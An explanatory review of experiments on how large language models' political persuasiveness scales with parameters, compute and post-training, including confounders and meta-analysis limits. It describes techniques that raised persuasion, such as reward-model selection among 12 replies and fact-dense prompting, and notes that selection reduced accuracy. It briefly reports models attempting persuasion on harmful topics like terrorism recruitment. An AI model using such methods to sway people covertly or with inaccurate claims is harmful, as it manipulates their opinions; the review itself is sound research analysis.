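The table also gives rough evidence on whether extra parameters and extra training text are equally useful. Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B took almost the same compute to train, but the Qwen model has four times the parameters and was 2.1 points more persuasive. Llama3-8B was also no more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, despite having nearly four times the training text. Among the larger models, though, Llama3-70B was 1.7 points more persuasive than Qwen1.5-72B, which is about the same size and was trained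 on a fifth as much text. These comparisons are between different model families, so differences in the quality of the text could explain any of them. They do suggest that two models trained with equal compute can differ in persuasiveness by more than the fitted slope predicts for a tenfold increase in compute.

### How the gains can be both reliable and modest

The paper describes the persuasive gains from scale as "reliable". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that led the study with university researchers, calls them "modest" in its summary for general readers, *How do AI models persuade?* The descriptions are compatible because "reliable" refers to the consistency of the gains and "modest" to their size.

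The return is reliable. The pooled slope is nearly six times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it, and weighting participants to match the UK population by age, sex and education hardly changes it. The gains are modest because other changes add as much for far less money. Asking a model to use facts and evidence, instead of just telling it to be persuasive, added 2.29 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 28 times the compute to get the same gain from scale. Even a hundredfold increase is predicted to add less than the 3.50 points that separated two versions of GPT-4o, and AISI has this comparison with post-training in mind when it calls the gains modest.

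Personalization, which meant giving models information about the person they were talking to, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. This is slightly less than the 0.48 points expected from doubling the training compute.

The effect of scale also looks less modest over the whole range of models. Llama3-405B took about 5,000 times as much compute to train as Qwen1.5-0.5B, and its persuasive effect was about seven times as large. Scale therefore matters a great deal in choosing between those two models. For a company already training the largest models, the next tenfold increase in compute is expensive and would raise a 10.6-point effect by about 15%.

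### Estimates from 2026

No study published in 2026 appears to have fitted a new curve to people's opinions after conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a single study for its figure of around 1.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. This figure matches the slope for chat-tuned models, so it is probably the same result and should not count as independent confirmation.

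*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a newer paper by AISI researchers, reports that a mix of leading commercial models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points across the first two of its four studies. That is 3.3 points above the 10.6-point baseline from the earlier experiments, which is close to the gain the pooled line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

The match is probably a coincidence, because the newer experiments differed from the earlier ones in several ways. They always told the models to use facts and evidence, which had been the most effective of the eight strategies. Championship debaters chose the issues they expected to argue most persuasively. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, compared with an average of 9 in the earlier experiments, and the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The mix of models also included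 GPT-4o, which was already in the earlier experiments.

When the researchers limited the same models to replies of human length and speed, the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, more than the earlier line predicts from a hundredfold change in compute. Because the conditions of a conversation can matter this much, estimating a new slope would require testing models of known compute under the same conditions.

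## Why larger models persuade more

A fitted curve shows how persuasion has risen with scale but not why, and the reason matters for predicting how persuasive larger models will be. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* raises this problem with its own result. If larger models persuade more because they use more emotional language or supply more detail, future models could do more of both, and persuasion could keep rising. But if they persuade more only because they make fewer basic mistakes, the gains should stop once the mistakes are gone.

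The single-message experiment favors the explanation based on mistakes. The conversation experiments point instead to the amount of information a model supplies, but that amount seems to explain less of the effect of scale than the published figures first suggest.

### The task-completion argument

A message completes its task if it is legible, stays on topic and argues for the assigned side. The argument that single messages are near a ceiling runs as follows:

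1. Larger models write more persuasive messages.
2. They do so because their messages complete the task more reliably.
3. The leading models already complete it every time.
4. Making models larger will therefore add little.

The upward slope in the single-message experiment is good evidence that larger models write more persuasive messages. There is also little doubt that the leading models are reliable, because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both had the highest possible task-completion score. The explanation for why larger models persuade more is much less certain.

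The conclusion also requires task completion to explain all of larger models' advantage. If it explains only half, the other half could keep growing after every message is legible and on topic. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that size appears to help "only to the extent that" it improves task completion. In the published version, they say that if task completion is a true cause, larger models will gain little more from it. That leaves open whether larger models could gain in other ways.

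### How the researchers scored messages

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar, one for staying mostly on the assigned issue, and one for arguing mostly for the assigned side. One assigned position was that the US should not ban solitary confinement for juveniles in prison. A fluent essay condemning the practice would score 2 out of 3 because it argued for the wrong side.

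Two authors independently scored 200 messages and agreed on 581 of 600 judgments, and a third settled the rest. GPT-4 matched the resulting scores on 96% of judgments, so the team used it to score all 720 model-written messages and the ten human-written ones. It agreed with the human scores least often, 91.5% of the time, on whether a message argued for the right side.

A model's task-completion score is the average over its messages. The team estimated that models scoring 2 or below did not persuade at all, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. This is roughly the pattern that would result if a message with any of the three faults persuaded nobody. Suppose every faulty message has exactly one fault. Then a model that averages 2 has no usable messages, one that averages 2.5 has 15 out of 30, and one that averages 3 has all 30.

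The team also tested whether length, variety of vocabulary, readability, or the proportions of moral and emotional language predicted how persuasive a model was. None did so significantly. This counts against the idea that larger models persuade more by using more emotional or moralizing language. It is weaker evidence about length, because every prompt asked for about 200 words. The team did not report how many factual claims the messages made, so the experiment can't show whether larger models' messages persuaded more because they contained more information.

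### Adjusting for task completion

A variable that carries the effect of one thing on another is called a mediator. In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect of size splits into two parts:

total slope = direct slope + (a × b).

Here, a is how much the task-completion score rises per natural-log unit of size, and b is how much persuasion rises per point of that score among models of the same size. The direct slope is the remaining effect of size. The total slope was 1.26 points. If the strong version of the task-completion argument is right, the direct slope is zero.

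When Hackenburg and colleagues added the task-completion score to their main analysis, the coefficient on model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion still predicted persuasion. These results are consistent with larger models persuading more because they complete the task better.

However, a non-significant slope could still be large enough to matter. The interval around the original slope implies a standard error of about 0.31. If the adjusted slope had the same standard error, any value below about 0.6 would fail the usual significance test. A slope of 0.6 is about 1.4 points per tenfold increase in parameters, nearly half the original slope.

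The analysis is also weak evidence of causation, because the researchers did not plan it in advance or randomly assign either model size or task completion. Larger models might, for example, tend to have better training text, which makes them both more reliable and better at arguing. Adjusting for reliability would then shrink the coefficient on size, even if correcting the smaller models' mistakes would do little to make them more persuasive. The authors acknowledge that the score may only be correlated with a mediator they didn't measure, and advise holding the inference "lightly".

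The score also doesn't separate adequate arguments from excellent ones, since a dull but relevant message gets the same 3 as the best message anyone could write. The leading models' perfect scores therefore show that they have stopped making basic mistakes, but their arguments might still improve. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, further training on persuasive arguments made an 8-billion-parameter model more persuasive even after it had stopped refusing the task.

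If larger models persuade more only because their messages are more likely to be usable, size should help most on issues where a usable message persuades people most. Two issues in the preprint fit this pattern. Messages on affirmative action had small effects and sharply diminishing returns to model size, while messages on veterans' healthcare had larger effects and returns that diminished less sharply. Across all ten issues, though, the estimated correlation between the average effect and how steeply persuasion rises with model size is too imprecise to help test this explanation.

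### Whether size still helps once models complete the task

A more direct approach is to leave out the models that fail at the task and see whether size still matters among the rest. Claude 3 Opus and Qwen1.5-7B tied in the single-message experiment, which suggests that size may not matter much, but too few people read Qwen1.5-7B's messages to rule out a difference of a few points.

Larger models do seem to keep an advantage in conversation. The second British experiment included chat-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, which come from the same family and were trained on the same amount of text. Hackenburg and colleagues report a persuasive effect of 5.9 points for the smaller model and 8.1 for the larger one. The larger model took about 50 times as much compute to train, so the difference is about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in compute.

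The result is similar in the first experiment. The three chat-tuned models with fewer than 7 billion parameters were the most likely to have written poor English or lost track of the subject. A line fitted to the other seven models still rises by about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.9 when the same method is applied to all ten. With seven models from two families, the margin of error on the 1.6 is roughly 0.7 points. The smallest models therefore account for some of the slope, but probably not most of it.

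This result makes it less likely that basic coherence alone makes larger models more persuasive in conversation. It does not refute the task-completion argument for single messages. Conversation is harder, because a model has to follow what the other person says and stay on its assigned side for several turns. An 8-billion-parameter model might write 200 good words every time and still fail at some of this.

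### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize a different explanation for persuasion in conversation: models persuade more when they make more factual claims. They used GPT-4o to count the statements that a fact-checker could check, such as those citing a statistic or a historical event, and it found 466,769 in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

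The main evidence comes from eight sets of instructions, or strategies, that the researchers assigned at random. Random assignment matters because people who are open to persuasion may keep talking longer, and longer conversations contain more claims. Simply comparing individual conversations could therefore make claims look more persuasive than they are.

The table shows results from a second round of conversations in the first experiment. Every participant who talked with a model in this round used the same version of GPT-4o, so differences in scale don't affect the results. All the strategies are compared with the same control group, so the differences in agreement between rows are also differences in persuasive effect.

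| Strategy | Claims per conversation | Mean agreement afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | 8.0 | 71.8 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debate | 3.9 | 70.3 |
| Choose freely among the other strategies | 3.4 | 70.0 |
| Tell stories | 2.2 | 69.9 |
| Show that other people agree | 3.3 | 69.4 |
| Be as persuasive as possible, with no further guidance | 1.6 | 69.2 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 1.0 | 68.9 |
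| Draw out the person's views before arguing | 0.9 | 68.5 |

Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 points in persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The average correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the number of claims could predict which strategies work best almost perfectly or hardly at all. With only eight strategies, the experiments give a much more precise estimate of the average trend than of how closely each strategy follows it.

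The result fits earlier research on how people persuade each other. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which new information shifted people's political attitudes toward the position it supported, largely regardless of what they believed beforehand. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned from the conversation also gave similar results to the count of claims.

Even so, one extra claim would not necessarily add 0.30 points. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies, and each one changes more than the number of claims. A model that first draws out a person's views makes fewer claims, but it also spends less of the conversation arguing. A model told to present evidence may also sound more confident. The estimate combines the effects of all these differences. The evidence on task completion has a similar problem, although random assignment makes this estimate somewhat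 stronger evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among developer post-trained models. Each condition is a combination of experiment, model, post-training, strategy and personalization. The team predicted the average number of claims in each condition, then checked how well those predictions accounted for differences in opinion. They compared the result with the best prediction of opinion change they could make directly from the conditions.

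The 44% is therefore a share of the predictable differences between conditions. It doesn't mean that facts produce 44% of the persuasive effect, or that they explain 44% of the differences between people. The figure also includes anything that tends to accompany a high number of claims. For instance, if participants find a better model more interesting and talk with it for longer, that interest may partly explain the extra claims. The conditions with the most claims also tended to be the least accurate.

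### How much of the effect of scale claims can explain

Information density can explain why larger models persuade more only if larger models make more claims, or more effective ones. Hackenburg and colleagues say that to the extent that scale increased information density, it also increased persuasion, but they don't say how much density increased. Their supplement includes fits of persuasion and accuracy against training compute, but none for the number of claims. It does list claim counts for individual models in the later experiments.

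The published numbers suggest that the number of claims a model makes explains only a small part of the effect of scale. If each extra claim adds 0.30 points, chat-tuned models would need to make about six more claims for every tenfold increase in compute to account for their slope of 1.83 points. Llama3-405B was about 7.5 points more persuasive than Qwen1.5-0.5B, which would require about 25 extra claims per conversation. But the models in that round of conversations made only about four claims per conversation, averaged over the eight strategies, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 25 between the largest and smallest chat-tuned models.

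GPT-4o's results provide another check. In the conversations summarized in the table, it made about three claims on average and had a persuasive effect of 9.0 points. At the estimated rate, three claims would account for about 0.9 of those points. When instructed to draw out the person's views first, GPT-4o made fewer than one claim per conversation and still moved opinion by roughly 7.7 points. Evidently, a good argument can rely on reasons and examples that don't count as fact-checkable claims.

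Results from the extra training that the team designed to increase persuasion support a similar conclusion. In one method, a second model scored several possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would persuade most. Among chat-tuned models, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Claims and persuasion did rise together, as Hackenburg and colleagues say, but most of the increase in persuasion must have come from something else, unless each claim adds much more persuasion in this setting.

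All these calculations assume that every claim is equally persuasive, which may be wrong. The first claim in a conversation might matter more than the tenth, and a larger model might choose facts that answer a person's objection more directly. In that case, scale would make each claim more effective without adding many claims. These experiments don't test this directly. For now, the number of claims explains the differences between strategies better than it explains why larger models persuade more.

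### How both accounts can hold, and what they predict

The two explanations are compatible because they apply at different levels of ability and in different formats. A message has to make sense and argue for the intended side before any facts in it can help. A 200-word message that does both has limited room for anything more. A multi-turn conversation has much more room, so equally coherent models can still differ in how much they tell people and how well they respond.

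For single messages, the task-completion account predicts that models much larger than those of 2024 will be barely more persuasive, because they have no basic mistakes left to correct. It also predicts that smaller models will catch up as they become more reliable. Better post-training could make them more reliable without making them larger.

If the information-density account is right, further scaling will make models more persuasive in conversation only if larger models supply more information or use it better, and developers and users can get some of the same gains without scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 8 for the August 2024 version in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues assign the two versions the same training compute, so model size probably doesn't explain the difference. The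 figures come from different experiments, but the newer version also responded significantly more strongly to those instructions when the team compared the two directly.

Both accounts would be fairly easy to test. The 720 single messages are public, so researchers could discard every message that scored below 3 and refit the slope on the rest. They could also correct the faults in small models' messages and show the corrected versions to new readers. If task completion explains why larger models persuade more, the corrected messages should persuade about as well as those from the largest models.

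To test whether larger models persuade more in conversation because they make more claims, researchers could instruct a small and a large chat-tuned model to make the same number of claims, perhaps five in some conversations and fifteen in others. If the large model's advantage disappeared, the number of claims would probably explain it. If the advantage remained, it would have to come from something else, such as how well the model chooses its facts or answers objections.

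## What distorts estimates of the effect of scale

Randomly assigning people to models makes it fairly safe to say that one model persuaded more than another. It doesn't show that size caused the difference, because researchers can't randomly assign sizes to models, and a larger model usually differs from a smaller one in other ways too. Its developer may have post-trained it differently, released it later or trained it on better text. A difference that varies with size and also affects persuasion is called a confounder. If a study ignores a confounder, part of the confounder's effect looks like an effect of size.

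With one confounder and a straight-line fit, the error is easy to write down:

estimated slope = true slope + (p × q).

Ignoring a confounder shifts the estimated slope by p × q, where p is the number of points that one unit of the confounder adds to persuasion among models of the same size, and q is the number of units the confounder rises for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose models of the same size gain 1 point for each year later they are released, and models with ten times the compute came out two years later on average. A study that ignored release dates would overstate the slope by 2 points. If p and q had opposite signs, it would understate the slope.

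A wrong guess about a model's size can also distort the estimate, because it puts the model in the wrong place on the horizontal axis. An unusual set of issues can give a slope that is correct for those issues but not for others.

### Post-training

Post-training is the most serious confounder in the conversation experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect rose by only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models post-trained by their developers, compared with 1.83 points among the chat-tuned models. The third experiment shows how post-training can hide an effect of scale.

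| Model | Estimated compute (10^25 FLOP) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 21 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3-beta | 46 | 9.05 |

The newer GPT-4o was significantly more persuasive than each of the other three models, although GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 probably took far more compute to train. If the two versions of GPT-4o are equal in scale, as the researchers assume, the 3.14-point gap between them must come mostly from post-training. The direct comparison gives a slightly larger gap of 3.50 points, apparently because it also includes conversations in which a second model picked the most persuasive of several replies.

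The estimated effect of scale depends heavily on which version of GPT-4o is compared with GPT-4.5, even though both versions of GPT-4o are the same size. For each tenfold increase in compute, persuasion rises by about 2.6 points if the comparison starts from the older version but falls by about 1.7 points if it starts from the newer one.

The slope of 0.32 therefore doesn't show that scale has no effect on these models, because its interval includes 1.59 and, barely, 1.83 as well as zero. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two groups directly, the slope for developer post-trained models was lower by 1.39 points (interval 0.11 to 2.72). Chance alone is thus a somewhat unlikely explanation for the gap. Uneven post-training could easily produce it, and so could a real flattening of the curve, since most of the developer post-trained models are near the top of the compute range. The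 experiments can't separate these explanations.

Post-training can make the estimated slope too steep if the companies with the most compute are also best at post-training, or too shallow if they train their largest models to be cautious or brief. Even one company's post-training can change a lot in a few months. Llama3-405B, which the researchers chat-tuned on ordinary dialogues, was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the two took similar amounts of compute, so OpenAI's post-training gave GPT-4o no visible advantage in persuasion at that point. Seven months later, it seems to have given an advantage of about 3 points.

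Using the same post-training for every model, as in the chat-tuned comparison, removes most of this bias, but the same data might suit some model sizes better than others. Researchers can also post-train only models whose weights they can obtain, so this method provides little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

### Guessed sizes and a narrow range

The compute figures in the table are estimates. The GPT-4.5 figure is especially rough because Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, a ratio industry insiders had suggested.

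Random errors of this kind usually flatten a slope. Suppose the true sizes of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and the guesses scatter around the true sizes with a standard deviation of 0.4. The fitted slope then shrinks by a factor of

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69,

so a true slope of 1.6 points would look like 1.1. The guesses spread the models out horizontally without changing how persuasive they are.

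A consistent error in estimated model size can steepen the slope instead. In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately assumed a low figure of 300 billion parameters for the two commercial models. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters might move opinion by 5 points and a commercial model by 10. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters is then about 3.1 points if the commercial model has 300 billion parameters, but only 2.1 if it has 1.7 trillion.

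Researchers can avoid both problems by using models with published sizes. When they need to include commercial models, they can refit the curve under a range of assumed sizes, as in the single-message study. This shows how much the estimated effect of scale depends on the assumed sizes, but it doesn't make those sizes more accurate.

The largest models also tend to be close together in scale, which makes any slope fitted to them imprecise. The conversation analysis gave each experiment its own starting level, so only differences between models in the same experiment help determine the slope. Among developer post-trained models, the largest compute was about 29 times the smallest in the first experiment, 81 times in the second and 12 times in the third. Among the chat-tuned models in the first experiment, it was about 5,000 times the smallest.

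A rough calculation from the published compute figures suggests that this narrower spread alone would make the interval around the developer post-trained slope about 1.8 times as wide as the one around the chat-tuned slope. The actual interval is about 3.6 times as wide. The rest of the difference probably comes from greater scatter around the line, which would be expected if each developer's post-training affected persuasion differently.

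A narrow range of compute also magnifies the effect of any confounder on the estimated slope. Suppose post-training makes the larger of two models 3 points less persuasive. This lowers the slope by 3 points per tenfold increase in compute if the models differ by a factor of ten, but by only 0.75 points if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Release date and training data

Larger models are often newer, and their developers may have learned to choose better training text in the meantime. If so, the estimated effect of size includes progress that would also have improved a small model, and is too large. The estimate can also be too small when a company keeps improving a smaller model. For example, OpenAI released the newer version of GPT-4o a month after the larger GPT-4.5.

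Comparing models within a family removes much of this bias, since models in the same family usually date from around the same time. In the conversation experiments, the two chat-tuned models with the most compute were both from the Llama 3 family, and the smallest were all from Qwen1.5. If Llama's training text was better, that could in principle explain part of the slope.

The published effects suggest that differences between model families did not inflate the estimated effect of scale and, if anything, slightly reduced it. With every model weighted equally, a line through all ten chat-tuned models in the first experiment rises by about 2.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope is about 2.7 points within the Qwen1.5 family and 2.1 within Llama 3, or about 2.6 if the two families share a slope but have separate starting levels. These figures are approximate, and three Llama models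 are too few to say much about that family on its own. The single-message result also held after an adjustment for model family.

Even within a family, developers may train models of different sizes differently. The Qwen1.5 models with 7 billion parameters or more were trained on more text than the smaller ones. If persuasiveness is plotted against parameters, any effect of the extra text will look like an effect of size. This is less of a problem when it is plotted against compute, which already includes the amount of text. Neither measure accounts for the text's quality.

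### Very small models

A model that writes garbled or irrelevant text persuades almost nobody, so including one can make the fitted curve much steeper. Suppose three coherent models with 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters have persuasive effects of 6, 7 and 8 points. The slope is 1 point per tenfold increase in parameters. Adding a 1-billion-parameter model that writes nonsense and has an effect of zero raises the slope to 2.5 points.

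If small size causes incoherence, then incoherence is part of how size affects persuasion rather than a confounder, and the slope of 2.5 correctly describes the average gain across the four models. The slope would still be a poor guide to gains above 1 trillion parameters, where every model is coherent. Including the tiny models in the analysis therefore makes sense for choosing between a tiny model and a large one, but not for forecasting the next generation.

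The tiny models seem to matter less in practice than in this example. The single-message result held without Pythia-70M. In conversation, leaving out the three chat-tuned models with fewer than 7 billion parameters lowers the equally weighted slope from about 2.2 points to 1.6.

### Refusals and prompts

Commercial models sometimes refuse to write persuasive material. If a refusal has no effect on opinion, a model's measured effect is

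(1 − r) × e,

where r is the share of requests it refuses and e is its effect when it does try. A model that moves opinion by 10 points when it tries, but refuses a fifth of the time, would score 8. The missing 2 points are more than the pooled slope predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. Refusals flatten the curve if the largest models refuse most often and steepen it if the smallest ones do.

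The AI safety organisation FAR.AI has tested how often models try to persuade when asked, without measuring whether they succeed. In August 2025, its researchers found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models almost always tried on controversial or conspiratorial topics. They tried less often on plainly harmful topics such as recruitment for terrorism, although every model still tried in about a quarter of cases or more. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on the harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did.

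Model size doesn't explain how willing Gemini models were to persuade on harmful topics. Willingness rose and fell from one release of Gemini Pro to the next. In the Gemini 2 series, the lighter Flash models were more willing than the Pro models, but Gemini 3 Flash was less willing than Gemini 3 Pro. Willingness also varied within a single model. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade about 90% of the time with its reasoning set to low and about 25% of the time with it set to high. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which described the task as research, lowered its rate to 75%.

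Refusals probably did little to distort the results of the two main scaling studies. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo wrote every message that the single-message team requested, and the team had removed refusals from the examples it used to tune the open models. The conversation experiments covered ordinary political issues, which GPT-4o rarely refuses to discuss. Refusals could distort future studies more, especially those that go beyond ordinary politics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracies and about undermining human control of AI, while earlier models had refused almost none.

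The simplest remedy is to choose issues on which every model complies, and to check this before recruiting participants. Dropping refused conversations afterwards is riskier because, if a model is more likely to refuse when a participant expresses extreme views, the remaining participants will no longer be comparable with the control group.

A model might also comply but argue less forcefully than it could. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether this had made GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus look less persuasive than they were, which would have flattened the single-message curve. They thought it unlikely, because training that weakened a model's arguments would probably also harm its creative writing and other useful skills. This is a reasonable argument that developers didn't suppress persuasiveness deliberately, but the later gap between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that post-training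 can change it by several points, whether or not the developer intends it.

A vague prompt may bring out most of what a weak model can do but only part of what a strong one can. In the conversation experiments, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o both gained more from being told to use facts and evidence than the older GPT-4o did. The gaps between models therefore depend on the prompt, and a study that used only a poor prompt could understate the effect of scale.

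Because the researchers assigned the eight strategies at random, no model had an advantage from better prompts. But the slope is an average over those strategies, whereas a political campaign would presumably look for the best one. Researchers could estimate the slope for the best prompts by trying many prompts on each model with one group of participants, then testing each model's best prompt on a new group.

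### Message length, issues and participants

Larger models may write longer messages, and longer messages may persuade more. The extra length belongs in the effect of scale if longer answers are part of what a larger model offers its users, but researchers need to hold length constant to test whether larger models argue better in the same space. The single-message experiment came close to fixing the length by asking for about 200 words, though Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have persuasive abilities that a message this short can't reveal.

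The choice of issues can make the effect of scale look smaller than it is. If most participants already agree with a proposal, their ratings start near the top of the scale, and better models have little room to raise them more than weaker models do. In the British experiments, the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points among all participants and by 15.2 among those who had initially disagreed. The same models would have looked more persuasive on issues with more opponents, and the differences between them might also have been larger. Both teams reduced this problem by choosing moderate issues, and testing many issues makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

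The choice of issues confounds the estimate when large and small models argue about different ones. This happened to some extent in the conversation study, where most of the small models appeared only in the first experiment, which covered ten issues, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 appeared only in later experiments that drew on 697. The separate starting levels in the analysis correct for this if the new issues raise or lower every model's effect by the same amount, but not if scale matters more on those issues.

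Both studies recruited people through Prolific, so their participants were not a random sample of either country. The researchers assigned participants at random, so this can't confound the comparison of models within each experiment, but the slope might not apply to the general public. Participants in the conversation study had to pass a short writing test and were paid to be attentive. If larger models persuade mainly by supplying more detailed arguments, these participants may notice the difference more than a distracted voter would, and the slope would be too steep for everyday conditions.

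Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects measured on paid online participants correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. Weighting their own data to match the census also barely changed the results, but weighting can't correct for differences in attention. Accounting for those differences would take a field experiment in which people come across models of different sizes in ordinary life and can ignore them.

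### Why pooling published studies does not settle the matter

Combining studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a confounder they share. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* illustrates this problem. It combined 12 results from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and compared three groups of models: GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, several versions of GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

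The differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.596), but the estimates were very imprecise. The GPT-3 group scored 0.06 standard deviations below the GPT-4 group, with an interval from 0.25 below to 0.12 above. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, 0.25 standard deviations would be about 6 points. That is more than the pooled conversation slope predicts from a thousandfold increase in compute, so the result is compatible with either no advantage or a large one for the newer models.

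The 12 results also measure how persuasive a model is relative to human persuaders, rather than its effect relative to a control group. A model could therefore score badly because the human writers were unusually good. The outcomes varied too, from support for a policy to readers' ratings of how effective a message was.

Model type was also closely tied to study format. All five results for the GPT-3 group came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. Only the GPT-4 group included both, with two results for each. Any difference between the GPT-3 and Claude results could therefore be partly or wholly due to format.

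The authors tried to separate these influences by adjusting for model group, format and topic together. This reversed the order of the first two groups, and the GPT-3 group was estimated to be 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive than the GPT-4 group (interval 0.02 to 0.42). The reversal is weak evidence because the analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and the authors warn that it may be fitting noise. Single messages about health are the only combination of format and topic that the two groups share, and each group has just one study of it.

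The same problem affects the trend over time. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, the earliest studies tended to find models somewhat less persuasive than humans, and the average moved towards equality as later studies were added. Better models could explain this, but the later studies also used conversation and personalization more. Pooling studies would be much more informative if each one tested several models of known size under the same conditions. A meta-analysis could then combine the slopes found within each study.

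### How a real slope can disappear

Suppose persuasion truly rises by 2 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A company has three models and uses the same post-training for the two smaller ones. For the largest, it switches to a new method that makes answers shorter and more neutral, which lowers the model's persuasive effect by 2 points.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Effect with the original post-training | Effect as released |
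|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.2 × 10^25 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 × 10^26 | 10 | 8 |

A line through the released models is flat. In the earlier formula, p is −2 and q is 1, so the estimated slope is 2 + (−2 × 1) = 0. The change in post-training that causes this is smaller than the measured gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

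If the researchers knew about the switch, they could add a term for the new method to their analysis. The slope would then depend entirely on the two smaller models. If all three models had different post-training, the researchers could not separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

A better design would apply both methods to all three models and test the resulting six versions on the same issues, with the same prompts and randomly assigned participants. If the new method lowers persuasion equally at every size, the effects are 8, 9 and 10 points with the original method and 6, 7 and 8 with the new one, and the slope is 2 in both cases. If the new method lowers persuasion more for large models than for small ones, the two slopes differ. The first British experiment included one such pair, Qwen1.5-72B with the researchers' chat-tuning and with Alibaba's own post-training, but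 estimating a slope for each method would require pairs at several sizes.

The models should also be much further apart in scale than the three in the table. If each model's effect has a margin of error of 1 point, three evenly spaced models spanning a tenfold range of compute estimate the slope with a margin of about 1.4 points. Over a 10,000-fold range, the margin falls to about 0.35 points.

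## Compute spent after pre-training

The scaling curves plot persuasiveness against parameters or pre-training compute, but developers and users can also use compute after pre-training. A shallow slope for pre-training therefore doesn't show that other uses of compute add little persuasiveness. In the British experiments, some of these later uses added more than pre-training did.

Further training changes a model's parameters, and the developer pays for that compute once. Choosing among candidate replies and reasoning for longer leave the parameters unchanged, but whoever runs the model pays for the extra compute with every reply. In the first method, the model writes several answers to the same message, and a scoring procedure picks one to send. In the second, the model writes out intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before it replies. A model that writes 12 candidates uses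 about 12 times as much compute for writing as a model that writes one, yet both sit at the same point on the horizontal axis of a scaling curve.

### Imitating successful conversations and selecting replies

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making the chat-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B more persuasive. The first was to train the models further to imitate about 9,000 earlier conversations in which people had changed their opinions more than expected.

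The second method selected replies with a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would eventually move. At each turn, the Llama model wrote 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The paper classes both methods as post-training, although selection didn't change the Llama models' parameters.

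The team tested each method alone, both together and neither:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-405B | Advantage of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.93 | 7.64 | 1.71 |
| Imitation | 6.72 | 7.81 | 1.09 |
| Selection | 8.97 | 9.76 | 0.79 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 | 0.86 |

The 7.64 is lower than the 8.1 points given earlier for the same model, apparently because the earlier figure also includes a group of conversations in which the model was always told to present information.

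Across both models, selection added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). Imitation added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which is not significantly different from zero. Even the upper end of that interval is well below the gain from selection.

The experiment doesn't show why imitation failed, but there are two plausible reasons. First, a conversation can succeed because the person was already open to changing their mind, so successful conversations can contain weak arguments. The reward model learned from failures as well as successes, which may have helped it distinguish good arguments from receptive people. Second, the examples came from models that were not clearly more persuasive than Llama-3.1-405B, so copying them would have improved it little.

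The null result for this form of imitation does not extend to further training in general, which increased persuasion in the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues.

Selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9.

### Why selection helps some models less

Selecting replies with a reward model added only 0.63 points on average (0.21 to 1.05) to developer post-trained models. The effect was −0.08 points in the second experiment and 0.80 in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

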